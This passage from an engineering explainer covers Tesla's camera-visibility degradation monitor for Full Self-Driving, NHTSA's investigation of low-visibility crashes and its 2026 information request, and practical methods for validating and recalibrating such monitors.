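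The same survey points out that no single response is safe in every situation. Stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, and a car that stops in its lane in fog is a hazard to drivers behind it.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla has put a monitor of this kind into ordinary cars. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver-assistance system perceives the road only through cameras, and the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla began moving away from a combination of cameras and radar in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes chief executive Elon Musk's explanation that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio).

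During that change, Tesla developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. It monitors one assumption, that the cameras have adequate visibility. When glare, fog or dust violates that assumption, the system should detect the problem and warn the driver in time to respond. Cars without radar have few other safeguards if the warning comes late.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD engaged. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA sought to determine whether FSD could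 detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had changed.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, including newer model years, whether or not they have shown a fault. The number of crashes under investigation had risen to nine, still with one death, and NHTSA listed six more recent incidents to examine.

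NHTSA had also narrowed its description of the problem, and the investigation is now mainly about the monitor. In 2024, the agency described the system's controls failing to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026, it described the degradation detection system failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

### Findings and allegations

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The conditions included glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings in which FSD did not detect the conditions or gave an alert too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle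 ahead or never detected it.

These findings concern particular crashes, and NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect. It writes that the data "raise concerns" and still uses the term "alleged defect" in its letters to Tesla. The findings also leave out how many of the nine conditions went undetected, how many triggered a late alert, and how many seconds before impact any alert came.

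NHTSA's opening document for the engineering analysis (2026) extends the concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. It would not necessarily have prevented them, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to respond. By March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

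In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla made the stronger claim that its cameras have a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this capability worked in all conditions, a glare alarm would be unnecessary, but NHTSA has published no test results that would confirm or refute the claim.

### Tesla's account

Tesla publicly maintains that responsibility stays with the driver. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) covers a separate investigation into traffic violations under FSD. Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and they must be ready to intervene at all times. This is a fair description of how the system should work, but it does not resolve the question about the monitor, because a driver who is ready to intervene still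 needs to know when the cameras cannot see, especially if the driver's own view is clear.

Most of the technical part of Tesla's account is confidential. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm, because its submission explained how FSD works in reduced visibility and how Tesla analyses incidents. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. The public therefore knows Tesla's estimate of three crashes out of nine only from NHTSA's summary and cannot check how Tesla reached it.

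### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene.

Several of NHTSA's requests correspond to stages of the reaction-time budget. For each condition that makes FSD disengage, the agency asks for the time from when the obscurity first comes into view to when the system detects it, from detection to the driver alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also asks about any braking or steering before disengagement. For each crash, it asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

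Engineers could use these intervals to find what went wrong. If the system took several seconds to recognise glare, it would need a better signal or a lower threshold. If it recognised glare quickly but did not alert the driver, the fault would be in how it decides when to issue an alert. If the alert came in time but the driver did not respond, the warning might be too weak. NHTSA states that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and asks Tesla for the reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. Such a change could make drivers slower to take over without affecting the monitor's detection score, though NHTSA has not said that the update contributed to a crash.

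NHTSA also asks for true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the monitor, which it calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It requests the thresholds and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data. It separately asks about updates that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards. With these figures, NHTSA could calculate catch rates and false rejection rates like those in the runway experiment.

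Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and the title alone does not show that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA granted a partial extension on 6 August (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In mid-October 2026, Digital Trends still described the investigation as open and reported no recall or defect decision.

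### What nine crashes can establish

If NHTSA's findings are right, a monitor built for known, ordinary conditions such as glare and fog can miss them in normal use or warn too late. Listing a condition in the assumption register is therefore not evidence that the check for it works.

Investigators cannot tell from the crashes alone how often the monitor fails. Suppose cars using FSD encounter glare a million times, the monitor warns too late in 1 per cent of cases, and one late warning in 1,000 leads to a crash. There would be ten crashes. There would also be ten if the monitor warned too late in 10 per cent of cases and one late warning in 10,000 led to a crash. In both cases, investigators who looked only at the crashes would find a late warning every time. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give crashes per mile but not failures per encounter with glare.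 Tesla also described data and labelling limitations that prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla's figure of three crashes out of nine is just as hard to generalise. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that the update might affect would be about 7 to 70 per cent.

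The published findings also do not show whether synthetic glare tests would have caught the problem before release. The 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions do not include sun glare or airborne dust. A dedicated glare test might have revealed the weakness, but it might have missed it if the synthetic glare differed from real glare in the features the monitor uses. Replaying recordings of the nine crashes alongside synthetic versions of the same scenes would help settle this, but only Tesla and NHTSA are likely to have the recordings.

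### A monitor that watches the driver

By contrast, regulators' review of Tesla's older driver-assistance product, Autopilot, focused on its monitoring of the driver, not the road. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US vehicles because Autopilot's controls were insufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. Its software update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks, and let the system suspend its steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

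In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether this remedy was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and its own tests. Digital Trends points out that a high completion rate for such an update shows only that the cars received it. As with the visibility monitor, the evidence of whether it worked came from what happened after the update.

The driver monitor also has operating conditions. Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that follows the driver's face and eyes. According to Digital Trends, the owner's manual says this monitoring will not activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can therefore dazzle the cameras that face the road and also lead drivers to put on sunglasses, which can disable the check that they are ready to take over.

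UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* reports, citing Electrek, that the new version should make visual monitoring available more often for drivers in hats and sunglasses. The update also makes attention monitoring less strict in higher-speed driving profiles. If drivers pay less attention as a result, they will take longer to take over, and at higher speeds the car travels farther during each second of delay.

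### Keeping a monitor valid

A log of alarms lets engineers compare the planned reaction-time budget with what happens in use. Each entry should record when the condition began, when the monitor first registered it, when the alarm sounded and when the person or computer responded. It should also include the camera, model version, monitor version and threshold. Engineers need the version records to tell whether an update helped. Other updates can make this harder to judge. In its Autopilot query, NHTSA noted that Tesla had released changes outside the recall to reduce hydroplaning crashes and certain high-speed turn-lane collisions, and it planned to examine their effects as well.

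Missed failures raise no alarm, so engineers have to look for them in other evidence, starting with unprompted takeovers by the crew and runway boxes that disagree with the position data. For each missed failure, the engineer should check whether the assumption register lists the condition that caused it. If the condition is missing, the register needs a new row. If the condition is listed but its signal barely changed, the row needs a different signal. If the alarm came too late, the threshold, confirmation time or response has to change.

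Engineers should keep the frames from every missed failure and replay them through each new version of the monitor, with some recordings reserved for testing. A new version that catches all 30 failures in a reserved set could still miss about 10 per cent of failures of that kind.

Changes to the system call for different repairs.

| Change | What to refit | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New camera, lens or image processing | Image statistics, activation ranges and camera alignment | Detector errors, missed errors and false alarms on matched views |
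| Retrained detector | Activation ranges | Catch rate and false rejection rate, even if the detector is more accurate |
| New airports | Runway database and calibration set | False alarms at each new runway |
| New alert sound or display | Nothing in the monitor | Time the crew take to respond |

An activation monitor cannot be reused unchanged after the network is retrained, because its ranges describe the old network and the same neuron may now respond to something else.

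A camera change can be harder to notice. Suppose ordinary frames have normally distributed scores, and the threshold rejects the highest 1 per cent. If a new camera raises every score by one standard deviation, false alarms rise to 9 per cent and the crew will soon complain. If it lowers every score by that amount, false alarms fall to 0.04 per cent, but the monitor becomes less sensitive to fog. An unexplained drop in alarms after maintenance should therefore prompt the same checks as a rise. The crew should not rely on the monitor until engineers have replayed ordinary approaches and known failures through the new camera.
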